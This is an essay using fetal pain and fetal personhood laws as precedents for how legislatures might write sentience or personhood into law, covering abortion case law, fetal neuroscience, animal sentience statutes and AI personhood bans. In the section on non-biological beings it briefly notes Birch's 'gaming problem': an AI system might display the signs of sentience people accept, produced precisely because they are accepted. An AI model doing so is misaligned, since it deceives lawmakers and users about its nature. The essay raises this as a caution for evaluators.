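# Fetal pain and fetal personhood laws as precedents for legislating sentience

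## What it means to write sentience or personhood into law

A legislature can write into a statute a claim about a being's nature, such as that it can feel pain or that it is a person. In the United States, most experience with such claims comes from abortion. Since the 1980s, members of Congress and state legislatures have drafted fetal pain laws, which impose a duty or a ban on the grounds that a fetus can feel pain, and fetal personhood laws, which treat an embryo or fetus as a person for some or all legal purposes. The drafters took a position on questions that scientists and philosophers still dispute, and they attached consequences to it, ranging from mandatory warnings by doctors to criminal bans.

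Legislators have started to write the reverse of fetal pain and personhood laws for artificial intelligence. Several states have passed laws that bar AI systems from being legal persons, and some bills also declare that AI has no sentience or consciousness.

### Feeling, mattering and being a legal person

Laws about sentience or personhood tend to conflate the claims that a being can feel, that it matters morally, and that it is a legal person, though none of these claims implies the next.

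Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. It is easy to confuse with nociception, the nervous system's detection of and reaction to harmful stimuli, which can occur without felt pain. IASP, the International Association for the Study of Pain, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that goes with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembles one that does. It adds that activity in sensory neurons is not enough on its own to infer pain. In *Fetal Pain*, a review for doctors who perform procedures on fetuses, the obstetricians Dominsky and Solt (2026) point out that harmful stimuli can alter brain activity and behavior even when sleep or anesthesia has reduced awareness. So a jerk of the limb or a surge of stress hormones is good evidence of nociception but does not settle whether a being is sentient. IASP also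 notes that a human or an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain.

Moral status is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines it as mattering morally for one's own sake. Immanuel Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it might lead people to mistreat one another, which gives animals no moral status under this definition. Whether sentience is enough for moral status depends on the theory. For utilitarians it is, because they count every pain and pleasure, whoever has it. Kant tied moral status to autonomy, the capacity to set one's own ends by reasoning, so on his view the capacity to feel pain is not enough. Other philosophers consider what a being could become, and some extend moral status to trees, species and whole ecosystems. Proof that a being feels pain would therefore settle whether it has moral status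 only for people who already accept that sentience is enough.

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. Lawyers call human beings natural persons to distinguish them from other legal persons, such as corporations. A corporation feels nothing, yet it can own property, sue and pay fines. The law grants it personhood as a way to organize human affairs, without having to find that it is sentient.

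A laboratory mouse is in nearly the opposite position. The evidence that it can feel is strong, but it is not a legal person. Researchers have built a scale for assessing its pain. The 2025 review *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals* explains that an observer scores five features of the mouse's face, including the eyes, ears and whiskers, from 0 to 2. A grimace is only behavior, so the scale measures pain only if the mouse consciously feels it. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which researchers opened for signature by experts in 2024, describes the scientific support for conscious experience in mammals as "strong". Yet the Animal Welfare Act, the federal law on the treatment of research animals, defines "person" to include a corporation and "animal" to exclude mice, rats and birds bred for use in research.

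Congress wrote that exclusion into the Act in 2002, and it did not do so on the ground that mice feel less than hamsters, which the definition covers. In the same statute it ordered a study of what including rats, mice and birds would involve. The study was to estimate how many facilities used them, what compliance would cost and how to keep the burden down. Nothing on the list concerned pain. (Some of those facilities come under other federal rules or guidelines, so the mice are not wholly without protection.)

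Newborns kept their moral and legal status as persons even while doctors doubted that they could feel pain. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia* (Yuki, Matsunami and colleagues, 2017) recounts that for decades people believed newborns could not feel pain. A report from the 1980s found that 77 percent of newborns who had one common operation, the closing of a blood vessel near the heart, were given only a muscle relaxant, alone or with nitrous oxide. A muscle relaxant stops movement but does not relieve pain. Dominsky and Solt explain the practice a little differently, saying that clinicians feared the risks of opiates and had no real evidence that newborns were insensitive to pain. As for moral status, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that infants have it in full, the highest degree there is, even though philosophers have struggled to find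 a theory that explains why infants have it and most animals do not.

Evidence about recovery changed the practice. In the mid-1980s Anand and colleagues compared 16 premature babies who had the same operation under nitrous oxide, some with the opioid fentanyl and some without. The babies given fentanyl needed less help from a ventilator afterwards and had fewer complications. This is consistent with the babies having felt pain, but the medical results alone would justify anesthesia. Dominsky and Solt likewise separate the questions of whether a fetus reacts to harm, whether it feels pain and whether doctors should give it painkillers.

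The U.S. Congress' *Born-Alive Infants Protection Act of 2002* treats newborns as persons without mentioning whether they can feel. Under the Act, the word "person" in any federal statute or regulation includes every human infant born alive, at any stage of development. An infant counts as born alive if it breathes or has a heartbeat, a pulsing umbilical cord or definite movement of voluntary muscles. A baby born without the higher parts of the brain is therefore a person under the Act if it breathes, even though it may never have any experiences. The Act states that it neither affirms nor denies any legal status before birth.

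People dispute all three claims about a fetus, and the phrase "fetal personhood" adds to the confusion. Lens (2025), a law professor who opposes fetal rights, notes in *Fetal Value & the Pregnant Person's Right* that the phrase combines the claim that a fetus is a person with the claim that it has rights. Lens argues that neither claim implies the other, since children and felons are people who lack certain rights, and corporations have rights without being people. Many laws called "fetal personhood" laws give the fetus no rights. For example, a wrongful death statute that covers a fetus lets the parents sue for their own loss.

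Even full constitutional personhood for fetuses might have less effect than either side expects. *What Personhood Means*, a critical essay on the personhood movement prompted by Mary Ziegler's 2025 history of it, disputes some scholars' assumption that every state would have to ban abortion if a fetus were a person under the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long read it as a protection against the state and not against private people, so a state that merely fails to stop a private act does not violate it. The argument depends on the Court keeping that reading, which advocates of fetal personhood hope to change. It is still a useful warning to anyone drafting a law about persons, because the word "person" by itself determines very few legal consequences.

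### Findings and the operative part of a law

A legislative finding is a statement of fact that a legislature writes into a law to justify it. In a federal statute, the findings usually come after the title and before the operative provisions, which define terms, impose duties, forbid conduct and set penalties. In a simplified fetal pain law, the findings might state that a fetus can feel pain by 20 weeks after fertilization, and the operative provisions might ban abortion from that point on and set the punishment. Only the operative provisions can be violated, and a doctor who violates the ban can go to prison.

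Legislative findings are common. Shobe (2019), in *Enacted Legislative Findings and Purposes*, counted 6,680 federal acts passed between 1985 and 2011. Findings, statements of purpose or both appeared in 21 percent of them, and in 63 percent of those at least twenty pages long. Congress has found that only six states spent half or more of certain Medicaid funds on care at home and in the community, which anyone with the accounts can check. It has also found that "[p]arents are best equipped to make decisions for their children", which is a policy judgment stated as a fact. A finding that some being can or cannot feel is worded like the Medicaid finding, but there are no comparable records to check it against.

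Findings get their tone partly from who writes them. According to Shobe, the political staff of members of Congress write the findings, while nonpartisan drafting offices often write the technical provisions. Those offices advise leaving findings out of bills and putting such material in committee reports instead. Members still include them, partly because findings are in plain language and can serve as a kind of press release. The Partial-Birth Abortion Ban Act of 2003, a federal ban on one method of abortion, is an extreme case, with fourteen findings that are about four times as long as the rest of the statute.

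The legal force of legislative findings is disputed. Killion (2022), in the Congressional Research Service guide *Understanding Federal Legislation*, states the usual position that findings generally have no independent legal effect and cannot override the plain meaning of the operative text. They are still part of the statute, and a court may consult them when the text is unclear or when someone challenges the law's constitutionality. The court may also decide that the findings fail to support the law. Shobe argues that judges should instead give findings the same weight as the rest of the act, because both houses voted on them and the president signed them, though judges should not use them to give words a meaning the text cannot support. Both authors are describing Congress, and state legislatures, which passed many of the laws at issue here, have their own drafting rules.

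Unlike a legislative finding, a statutory definition cannot be false, though it may be unwise or unjust. Courts apply it even where it departs from ordinary speech. Killion's example is a 2018 case about an employee who reported suspected securities fraud to senior managers but not to the federal securities regulator. The statute defined a whistleblower as someone who reports to the regulator, so the Supreme Court held that the employee was not a whistleblower and could not use the statute's protection against retaliation. No experiment could refute a law that defines "person" to include a fetus or to exclude an AI system. But a legislature that finds that a fetus feels pain, or that an AI system feels nothing, has made a claim about the world that could be wrong.

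A law can protect sentient beings without a finding that they are sentient. When Congress tightened the Animal Welfare Act in 1985, it made four findings, which concerned the usefulness of animal research, the development of alternatives, the federal money that fewer duplicate experiments would free, and the need to meet public concern so that research could continue. None of them states that animals can suffer, although the Act's declared purpose of "humane care and treatment" seems to presuppose it.

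### Two ways of counting weeks

Fetal pain laws usually set a threshold in weeks, measured by either gestational or postfertilization age. Gestational age is counted from the first day of the last menstrual period, and postfertilization age from fertilization, about two weeks later. Twenty weeks postfertilization is therefore about 22 weeks gestational.

Doctors mostly use gestational age, as Dominsky and Solt do, while many fetal pain bans use postfertilization age. A "20-week" ban and a paper on fetuses at "20 weeks" may therefore refer to fetuses two weeks apart. That gap matters because the dispute is over a short stretch of development. For instance, Dominsky and Solt write that nerve fibers from the thalamus, a relay for sensory signals, begin to enter the developing cortex at 23 to 24 weeks gestational age, which is 21 to 22 weeks under a postfertilization statute.

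### *Roe*, *Casey* and *Dobbs*

For almost fifty years the Supreme Court limited what a state could do with any claim about the fetus. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) held that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. States could not ban abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb. They could not regulate it in the first trimester, and from then until viability they could do so only to protect the woman's health. After viability they could ban it, with exceptions for her life and health. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept the viability line but let states regulate abortion from the start of pregnancy, and even try to persuade women against it, provided they put no "undue burden" on the choice. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) upheld a Mississippi ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, overruled both earlier decisions and returned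 the matter to elected representatives. Under the test Alito (2022) set out for the majority in *Dobbs*, an abortion law stands if the legislature could rationally have thought it would serve a legitimate state interest.

A fetus becomes viable at roughly 23 or 24 weeks of gestation. A ban at 20 weeks postfertilization, which is 22 weeks of gestation, therefore covered part of the period before viability, when *Roe* and *Casey* protected abortion. Until 2022, its drafters needed a reason that a court might accept in place of viability, and they offered fetal pain.

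## Choosing the trait the law turns on: pain, fertilization or species

Nebraska was the first state to base an abortion ban on fetal pain. Its Pain-Capable Unborn Child Protection Act, which the governor signed on April 13, 2010, bans most abortions from 20 weeks postfertilization. A law could instead protect the fetus from the point when a doctor can detect a heartbeat, from viability or from fertilization, or it could protect only members of the human species. A drafter could also ask whose interests legal protection would serve, rather than choose a single trait.

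### The case for a line at pain

Two weeks after the signing, Colb (2010), in *Nebraska Passes Law Prohibiting Abortion After Twenty Weeks*, called the act a significant development in anti-abortion thinking. Colb was a law professor who supported both abortion rights and animal rights. Abortion opponents had generally held that life begins at conception, so that a one-celled human embryo has the same claim to live as a newborn baby, whether or not it can suffer. The Nebraska act made its ban depend on the capacity to suffer, and from this Colb inferred that an abortion before the fetus can feel must be a lesser wrong.

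Colb saw the same concern behind the federal ban on "partial-birth" abortion, a method in which the doctor partly delivers a living fetus before killing it. But the ban depended on the position of the fetus, so a more common method remained legal even though, she noted, the Supreme Court acknowledged that it could be just as cruel. A law based on fetal pain would apply regardless of the fetus's position.

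Three years later, Colb compared pain with viability in *The Significance of the New “Pain Capable Abortion” Laws*, a column for the legal site Verdict. Viability depends on what hospitals can do. An artificial womb might one day make an eight-cell embryo viable, and Colb doubted that this would change the embryo's moral status. Colb also rejected the idea that a being counts as an individual only once it can live without another's body, because some conjoined twins would then never count. The ability to feel belongs to the fetus itself, so Colb considered it a stable and coherent basis for drawing a line.

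The principle may be stable, but the week at which it applies shifts as technology changes estimates of viability and research changes estimates of fetal sentience. Hospitals can at least count how many babies survive birth at 23 weeks, whereas nobody can count how many fetuses are sentient at a given week.

Colb also argued that anyone who forbids killing a fetus because it can feel pain has the same reason to object to killing cows, pigs and chickens for food, since they can suffer too. She thought consistent supporters of the act would give up meat, dairy and eggs. According to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), however, the act defines an "unborn child" as an individual organism of the species *Homo sapiens* from fertilization until live birth, which excludes other animals. The ban therefore protects only beings that are human and have also reached the stage where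 the legislature thought they could feel pain, and the argument from pain doesn't support the requirement that they be human.

If pain were all that mattered, painless abortion and painless slaughter would be unobjectionable. In *The Sentience Criterion*, a defense of their book on abortion and animal rights, Colb and Dorf (2017) argue that a being that has become sentient has something to lose, so ending its existence harms it in a way that never giving it existence does not. Justifying Nebraska's act requires some argument of this kind, because the act bans killing even when it is painless.

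### The fetus is inside someone else's body

Colb opposed criminalizing late abortions, for a reason that holds even if fetuses feel pain. She and Dorf think it wrong to abort a sentient fetus without a good reason, such as a substantial risk to the woman's health, but they also think the state may not force a woman to stay pregnant. A law against abortion requires one particular woman to sustain the fetus with her body, which they liken to forcing healthy people to donate a kidney. Other people can take over a baby's care, so a law against infanticide only forbids violence. Their argument follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who in 1971 defended abortion even on the assumption that the fetus is a person.

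This reasoning also supports a better defense of viability, which Colb offered in the same 2013 column. Before viability, a woman can end her pregnancy only by ending the life of the fetus. After viability, doctors can deliver it alive, which respects both her body and whatever interest the fetus has in living. This defense doesn't require the fetus to change at viability, and it still holds if better technology makes live delivery possible sooner.

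Birch (2024), who led the British government's review of the evidence on sentience in lobsters and octopuses, agrees in *The Edge of Sentience* that sentience does not settle abortion. He argues that the ethics of abortion depend mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, and that sentience is not enough to make a being a person. He accepts that fetuses may be sentient from the start of the second trimester, much earlier than Nebraska's cutoff, but does not see this as a reason to change the legal time limit.

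Nobis (2016), reviewing Colb and Dorf's *Beating Hearts*, objects that the book does not explain why a near-ban on late abortions would burden women much if early abortions were readily available, or why that burden would justify what might be terrible pain for the fetus. The objection is strongest where a woman could have acted earlier, but often she could not have. A British health minister said in a 2024 debate that about 1 percent of abortions took place at 20 weeks or later, and that 41 percent of those were on the ground of a risk that the child would be seriously handicapped (Parallel Parliament, *Foetal Sentience Committee Bill*, 2023). Doctors may discover such conditions only well into a pregnancy.

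### Fertilization and species

People who want legal protection to begin at fertilization can argue that every later line is arbitrary. An essay in Public Discourse, a conservative online journal, lists rival proposals, including implantation, sentience, quickening (when the woman first feels movement), viability, birth and self-consciousness, and argues that they cancel one another out. Some, such as self-consciousness, also exclude newborn babies. Disagreement among the proposals does not prove them all wrong, but fertilization has the advantage of coming before all of them, so a law that starts there leaves out no embryo that might deserve protection.

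The drawback is that the law then covers beings that seem very unlike babies. *Abortion, Bioethics, and Personhood*, a critical account from the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity, a Christian organization, reports that a federal panel on embryo research gave several reasons for denying early embryos the moral status of infants. The panel argued that such embryos are not yet settled individuals, that they have no possibility of sentience, and that a very high proportion die naturally. The philosopher DeGrazia (2023) points out that if embryos have full moral status, research that destroys them is impermissible. The same reasoning bears on birth control that may stop a fertilized egg from implanting.

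People who draw the line at fertilization usually do so because the embryo is human. The species criterion appeals to equality, since it covers every newborn baby and every person with a severe brain injury, whatever they can do or feel. But the philosopher Steinbock notes that people who agree on this criterion may still disagree about when a human being begins. Every cell in the body is human and alive, and so are eggs and sperm, so a drafter who chooses species still has to choose a starting point. Colb's objection was more basic. She could find no ability in a one-celled human embryo that other single cells lack, so the argument for protecting it rests entirely on its species.

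### Why opponents of all abortion backed a pain line

Opponents of abortion had reason to settle for a partial ban while *Roe* and *Casey* ruled out a total one. Colb suspected that some saw the pain line as a first step, chosen because voters would balk at a total ban, though she thought many supporters sincerely believed that the ability to feel mattered. In *Nebraska Law Prohibiting Abortion After 20 Weeks Is the New Frontier*, written for the anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life, Lyons (2010) welcomed the act as the first of its kind and expected a legal challenge. Venzor (2024), in *See You in Court*, calls the act "yet another milestone" after the state's ban on partial-birth abortion and a law about offering women ultrasounds.

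The act could not prevent many abortions directly. Nobis cites federal figures for 2012 in which only 1.3 percent of abortions took place at 21 weeks of gestation or later, and Nebraska's ban starts at 22 weeks. Supporters stood to gain more from establishing that a state could ban abortion before viability at all.

The resulting law has two incompatible rationales. Its definition of an unborn child starts at fertilization, but its stated purpose, which FindLaw reproduces, is to protect lives from the stage at which the fetus can feel pain. The operative text is consistent, because the definition sets what an unborn child is and the ban sets when abortion becomes illegal. The rationales conflict because the capacity for pain is irrelevant if what matters is being human from fertilization. A rationale based on pain, meanwhile, gives no grounds for objecting to most abortions. More than nine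 in ten of the American abortions in the 2012 figures took place before even Birch's cautious line at the start of the second trimester.

Colb predicted that the campaign for pain laws would make it harder to persuade the public that early abortions are as bad as late ones. Nobis raises the same possibility as a question. Neither offers evidence that it happened.

After *Dobbs* removed the viability limit, some campaigners turned to an earlier limit on abortion in Nebraska. *Supporting Nebraska Heartbeat Act* (2023), by the anti-abortion legal group Americans United for Life, cites the Court's statement that states may protect prenatal life "at all stages of development". It mentions fetal pain only as one item in a list of state interests. This fits Colb's idea of a first step, although one group's position in 2023 cannot show what all the supporters of the 2010 act wanted.

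A heartbeat is easier to detect than pain. Doctors can usually find cardiac activity with ultrasound from about six weeks of gestational age, and they don't need a theory of consciousness to interpret the result. A heartbeat is also a familiar sign of life, and the Born-Alive Infants Protection Act uses it as one. But a heart can beat in a being that feels nothing, and an embryo is alive before its heart starts beating. A heartbeat law is therefore as much a compromise as a pain law for people who believe protection should begin at fertilization.

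### From lobsters to fetuses

Colb reasoned from fetuses to animals, and anti-abortion groups in Britain and the United States later reasoned from animals to fetuses. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill required ministers to consider the effects of policy on sentient animals. In 2021 the government agreed to extend the bill from vertebrates to octopuses, crabs, lobsters and their relatives, relying on the Birch team's review of more than 300 studies.

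In *Science, Sentience and the Unborn Child*, written for the British group SPUC (the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children), Gibson objected that lobsters would now have a higher legal status than an unborn child, even though scientists had reached no consensus that lobsters are sentient. The American group Live Action made the same complaint under the title *In the UK, lobsters may soon have more protections than preborn humans*. It also quoted a pamphlet by anti-abortion members of the British Parliament, who said that a dog fetus at seven weeks has more protection in law than a human one.

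Lord Moylan, a Conservative peer, then proposed a committee on fetal sentience, modeled on the government's advisory committee for animals. He told the House of Lords in 2024 that he would be surprised if the minister wished to deny a human fetus "the same esteem as a lobster". Westminster Brief's *Foetal Sentience Committee Bill* records no progress after that debate. Parallel Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* (2021) shows that Moylan had opposed the animal bill, partly because he thought it changed the moral basis on which the British treat animals well.

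The argument is sound as far as it concerns evidence. Birch applies the same test to lobsters, fetuses and AI systems. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to help them design precautions. Adult lobsters and octopuses qualify, as do second-trimester fetuses. The philosopher Cheryl Abbate, whom Nobis cites, would give fetuses from eight weeks the same benefit of the doubt that some invertebrates receive. A legislature that accepts a realistic possibility of sentience for lobsters but demands near-certainty for fetuses should explain the difference.

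Equal treatment with lobsters would not give fetuses a right to life, however, since people may still kill and eat lobsters. Birch proposes banning slaughter methods that needlessly prolong suffering, such as boiling animals alive without stunning them first. The equivalent protection for a fetus would concern how it dies, and might include pain relief. The pamphlet criticized the law for doing nothing to ensure human fetuses a "humane death". The report by the same parliamentary group, Pro-Life APPG (2020), cites two researchers who favor pain relief in some abortions, one of them as standard practice in the second trimester.

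The comparison with dogs does not hold for most abortions. Moylan explained that the law on animal experiments protects fetuses from two-thirds of the way through gestation. In a human pregnancy that is about 27 weeks, which is later than the British limit of 24 weeks for most abortions. The comparison does hold for abortions on the ground of serious disability, which British law allows until birth. Baroness Barker, a Liberal Democrat, replied to Moylan that the fetuses in question are carried in the bodies of women, who are sentient beings themselves.

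Gibson ends by claiming equal protection for unborn children "regardless of the stage of their development". Sentience cannot support that conclusion, because by his own account the basic human nervous system is in place only by six weeks after conception, so the earliest embryos cannot feel. He has to rely on their being human, and if that is enough, whether lobsters are sentient is irrelevant to his argument.

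### Berg's theory: whose interests would personhood serve?

*Of Elephants and Embryos* (Berg, 2007) offers a way to choose that doesn't rely on a single trait. It describes two routes to legal personhood, which *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) explains in detail. A natural person must be biologically human and born alive. Anything else can qualify only as a juridical person, either because it has morally relevant interests of its own (for example, if it can suffer) or because its personhood would serve natural persons and society.

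Corporations qualify on the second ground, because their personhood lets people pool capital and lets anyone they injure sue them. Late-term fetuses and sentient animals might qualify on the first. Early embryos qualify on neither ground, because they cannot suffer and Berg thinks that making them persons would serve a purely symbolic purpose and could restrict other people's access to abortion and fertility treatment.

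Berg argues that the rights that come with legal personhood should extend no further than the reason for granting it. An animal that became a person because it can suffer might gain a right not to be tortured but would have no claim to own shares. Juridical persons' rights should also not infringe those of natural persons, so even a late fetus with some legal standing would not automatically prevail over the woman carrying it.

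Berg's theory explains why a corporation can be a person, which a rule based only on species cannot. But the drafter must still judge which social interests count. Kalantry acknowledges that some people see a social interest in the survival of embryos, for moral reasons or for population growth, but answers that the burdens on others may outweigh it. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) treats Berg's theory as a variation on the orthodox view of legal persons, with its own criteria for who should get rights and duties. Someone who rejects those criteria will not find the theory neutral.

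### Beings that are not biological

Most of these lines came out of arguments about pregnancy, and they give very different results outside it.

| Line | Where it falls in human pregnancy (gestational age) | Could it cover animals? | Could it cover a being that is not biological? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for pain | Disputed; 22 weeks in Nebraska's act | Yes | Yes, if the being can feel pain |
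| Heartbeat | About 6 weeks | Yes | No |
| Viability | About 23 or 24 weeks | Only by analogy | Only by analogy |
| Fertilization | About 2 weeks | Yes, unless the law adds species | No |
| Human species | Usually fertilization, though supporters may differ | No | No |
| Interests (Berg) | Birth for natural persons; perhaps late pregnancy for juridical persons | Perhaps | Perhaps |

A species line would deny personhood to an AI system whatever it could feel. Berg thought people might soon create or discover an entity that is not genetically human but has the same moral status as human beings. Idaho and Utah have taken roughly the species-line approach to AI. Liebman quotes the sponsor of Utah's law, who said that it identifies personhood "as a human being, and that's it". Both states nevertheless kept personhood for corporations.

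Some supporters of drawing the line at fertilization say that an embryo counts because of what it could become. Kalantry, who interviewed or wrote to the sponsors of both states' laws, observes that the same reasoning would favor AI, since some people predict that AI will come to share human characteristics. A defender of embryos could answer that an embryo itself grows into an adult, whereas a future AI with those characteristics might be a different system that replaces today's.

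A law based on pain could protect any being that feels it, but the word "pain" may be too narrow. Birch warns that some sentient animals may not feel pain, and Forrest argues in a *Yale Law Journal* essay that AI sentience need not resemble human senses or feelings. A law based on the capacity for good or bad experiences would avoid that problem, but the capacity would still be hard to prove. An AI system or its designer may learn which signs people accept as evidence of sentience and produce them for that reason. Birch calls this the gaming problem and advises discounting any sign that may have been produced this way.

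The bodily autonomy argument for abortion rights does not apply to AI, because an AI system does not occupy anyone's body. Colb and Dorf make the same point about animals, arguing that the freedom to eat a turkey sandwich is not comparable to freedom from having another being occupy one's body. If an AI system could suffer, its owners, its users and the people it might harm would still have interests to weigh against its own.

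Kalantry applies Berg's theory to AI and concludes that AI should not be a legal person now. She argues that AI has no morally relevant interests, and that making it a person would shield developers from lawsuits by people it injures. Her first argument relies partly on a description of AI as limited to specialized tasks. That description is out of date, and it concerns what AI can do rather than whether it can feel. Her argument about lawsuits applies whether or not AI can feel. But if an AI system proved sentient, Berg's limit on rights would allow a legislature to protect it from suffering without making it the defendant instead of its developer.

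## Weighing the scientific evidence on fetal pain

Nebraska's ban starts at 22 weeks of gestational age. By then, a fetus pulls away from a needle that touches it and releases stress hormones when one pierces its body. Scientists on both sides accept this but disagree about whether the fetus feels anything. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of the brain are needed to feel pain.

### The pathway from skin to cortex

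In an adult, a harmful stimulus activates receptors in the skin, and nerve fibers carry the signal to the spinal cord. From there the signal can return to the muscles and make them pull the limb away without involving the brain. It can also travel up the spinal cord to the thalamus and on to the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. A fetus also has a subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex that adults lack. Fibers from the thalamus pause in the subplate before they grow into the cortical plate, which becomes the mature cortex.

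In *Fetal Pain: A Systematic Multidisciplinary Review of the Evidence* (JAMA, 2005), Lee, Ralston and colleagues worked out when each link forms. In *The fetal pain paradox* (2023), Thill argues that fetuses may feel pain much earlier than Lee's team thought, relying partly on newer studies that date some of the links earlier.

| Link | Gestational age |
|---|---|
| Receptors in the skin | 7.5 weeks around the mouth, 15 weeks on the abdomen |
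| Reflex loop through the spinal cord | 8 weeks, in response to harmless touch |
| Fibers reach the thalamus | 7 to 8 weeks (Thill) or about 15 weeks (Dominsky and Solt) |
| Thalamus to subplate | 12 to 15 weeks (Thill) or 20 to 22 weeks (Lee and colleagues) |
| Thalamus to cortical plate | From 23 or 24 weeks |
| First signs that these connections work | 29 to 30 weeks (Lee and colleagues) |

Lee's team based its dates for the cortex on studies that examined only 7 to 12 specimens each and traced fibers involved in sight, hearing and other functions. Nobody had traced the fibers that carry pain signals in a human fetus, so the team had to infer their timing from the other fibers, which may develop on a different schedule.

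The most widely held view among medical bodies is that pain requires a connected cortex. Lee's team reasoned that a being in pain must consciously recognize a stimulus as unpleasant, which requires working connections between the thalamus and the cortex. Fibers from the thalamus may reach the cortex before they work, so the team looked for signs of function. At 29 weeks, stimulating a premature baby's body produces a consistent electrical response in the cortex, and at about 30 weeks the first brain waves typical of wakefulness appear. Someone who agrees that pain requires a connected cortex, but dates the connection from when the fibers arrive, would choose about 24 weeks instead.

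Others argue that the thalamus and subplate are enough for pain. In mid-pregnancy the subplate is about four times as thick as the cortical plate, and Thill regards it as the fetus's first cortical network, serving as the cortex until the cortical plate takes over. Lee's team had already considered this possibility and found no human study showing that the subplate transmits information about pain. Fitzgerald (2024), presenting the latest review by Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG) in *RCOG update on fetal awareness*, says that the early connections guide the growth of the cortex and do not carry sensory information.

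Others think that the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, can support feeling without the cortex. *When does consciousness arise?* (2026) argues that consciousness begins with feelings about the state of one's own body, such as hunger and pain, and that these depend on the upper brainstem. The psychologist Derbyshire notes in *What We Can Say About “Fetal Pain”* (2022) that brainstem structures are visible from seven weeks. He expects them to become mature enough to support some kind of pain at an unknown point in the second trimester.

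A fetus cannot feel pain at 22 weeks if pain requires a connected cortex. If the subplate or the brainstem is enough, it might feel pain at 22 weeks, but it might also feel pain well before then. The subplate view fits Nebraska's threshold only with the older dates, while Thill's dates would allow for pain at 12 weeks. A legislator who defends 22 weeks on scientific grounds therefore has to reject the cortical view and explain why the law leaves out younger fetuses.

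### Reflexes and stress hormones

A fetus may pull away from a needle whether or not it feels pain, because a reflex through the spinal cord can produce the movement alone. In a 1995 report that Thill lists, the needle accidentally touched the limbs of seven fetuses at 15 to 18 weeks during tests of the amniotic fluid. Six pulled the limb away sharply, and the seventh had a paralyzed limb. Lee and colleagues point out that people withdraw a limb from harm even when an injury has cut the spinal cord above it, and that infants born without functioning brain tissue above the brainstem withdraw from a touch. Healthy newborns withdraw from pressure far too light to bother an older child.

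Stress hormones are better evidence, because one comparison rules out some explanations other than pain. When a fetus needs a blood test or transfusion, a doctor can pass the needle through the fetus's abdomen into a vein in the liver, or into the umbilical cord where it joins the placenta. Only the abdomen has nerves. In 1994 Giannakoulopoulos and colleagues compared the two routes. When the needle went through the abdomen, the fetuses moved vigorously, and their levels of beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, rose by a median of 590 percent. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 183 percent. Needling the cord had no such effect. Thill gives the sample as 16 fetuses at 23 to 29 weeks, which is mostly later than the disputed period. A 2001 study of 51 fetuses found the beta-endorphin response from 18 weeks and the cortisol response from 20, and showed that neither came from the mother.

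The same group then tested whether a painkiller would reduce the response, giving the opioid fentanyl to 16 fetuses at 20 to 35 weeks before a transfusion through the abdomen (Fisk and colleagues, 2001). Fentanyl reduced both the rise in beta-endorphin and the shift of blood toward the brain that such needling causes. Thill's claim that painkillers "nullified" the fetal responses is too strong, because Lee and colleagues report that fentanyl did not significantly reduce the rise in cortisol.

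Some doctors take these results as evidence of pain. *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing of pregnant livestock animals* reviews the human debate and cites Bellieni and Buonocore, who argue that a dramatic rise in stress hormones, abolished by anesthesia, indicates that the fetus feels pain. Lee's team had already argued in 2005 that the body releases these hormones without conscious processing. Both hormones also rise during exercise, and they can stay high after surgery in adults whose pain is under control.

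The example of exercise doesn't explain the difference between the abdomen and cord groups. Both groups of fetuses had a needle inserted, but it passed through tissue with nerves only in the abdomen group. The experiments are strong evidence of nociception from about 18 weeks. They can't show that the fetuses felt pain, because nociception alone would produce the same difference, and an opioid can dampen nociception in the spinal cord and brainstem whether or not the fetus feels anything. Thill adds that anesthesiologists consider pain unlikely where hormonal stress responses are absent. Even if they are right, the presence of a response would not prove pain.

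Facial expressions seem more telling, since doctors use them to assess pain in newborns. Bernardes and colleagues filmed fetuses with ultrasound as doctors injected anesthetic into the thigh before surgery. In 13 fetuses at 28 to 33 weeks, scores on a set of seven facial movements distinguished the injection from rest and from being startled. The evidence for the weeks that matter most to Nebraska's law comes from a single fetus, at 23 weeks, which scored five out of seven. Fitzgerald objects that nobody compared this reaction with the fetus's response to a harmless touch, and that fetuses make the same grimace spontaneously.

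### Why surgeons anesthetize the fetus

Surgeons in the United States perform about 1,500 operations on fetuses a year, and they routinely give painkillers or anesthetics that reach the fetus. People who believe fetuses can feel pain often cite this practice as evidence, since it would seem odd to anesthetize a patient who cannot feel.

There are reasons besides pain to use anesthesia and painkillers in fetal surgery. Lee and colleagues list keeping the fetus still, relaxing the uterus so that the surgeon can reach the fetus and the placenta stays attached, and preventing stress responses, which are associated with worse outcomes in newborn surgery. Painkillers might also prevent lasting effects on the developing nervous system. After critics wrote to JAMA, the team repeated that it favored anesthesia in fetal surgery for the sake of the child's long-term health, and the team's university,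 UCSF (2008), later reminded the public of this. In 2021, the American Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine (SMFM) likewise suggested opioids for invasive fetal surgery, although it considered conscious pain unlikely at the age when many of these procedures take place.

Thill describes a spina bifida operation on a fetus at 24 weeks that surgeons began after inadvertently leaving out the fetal anesthesia. The fetus's heart slowed dangerously, then recovered after the doctors gave it epinephrine and the missing anesthetic. That is a good reason to anesthetize fetuses in later operations, whether or not they can feel pain. Some anesthesiologists also cite pain as a reason. A review that Thill quotes recommends fetal anesthesia in all invasive procedures, partly to "blunt any perception of pain." But this is a precaution against possible pain, and doctors can take it without having settled whether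 a fetus feels any.

None of the medical reasons for giving the drugs applies to abortion, because there is no future child whose health they could protect. The only remaining reason is that the fetus might suffer.

### What premature babies can tell us

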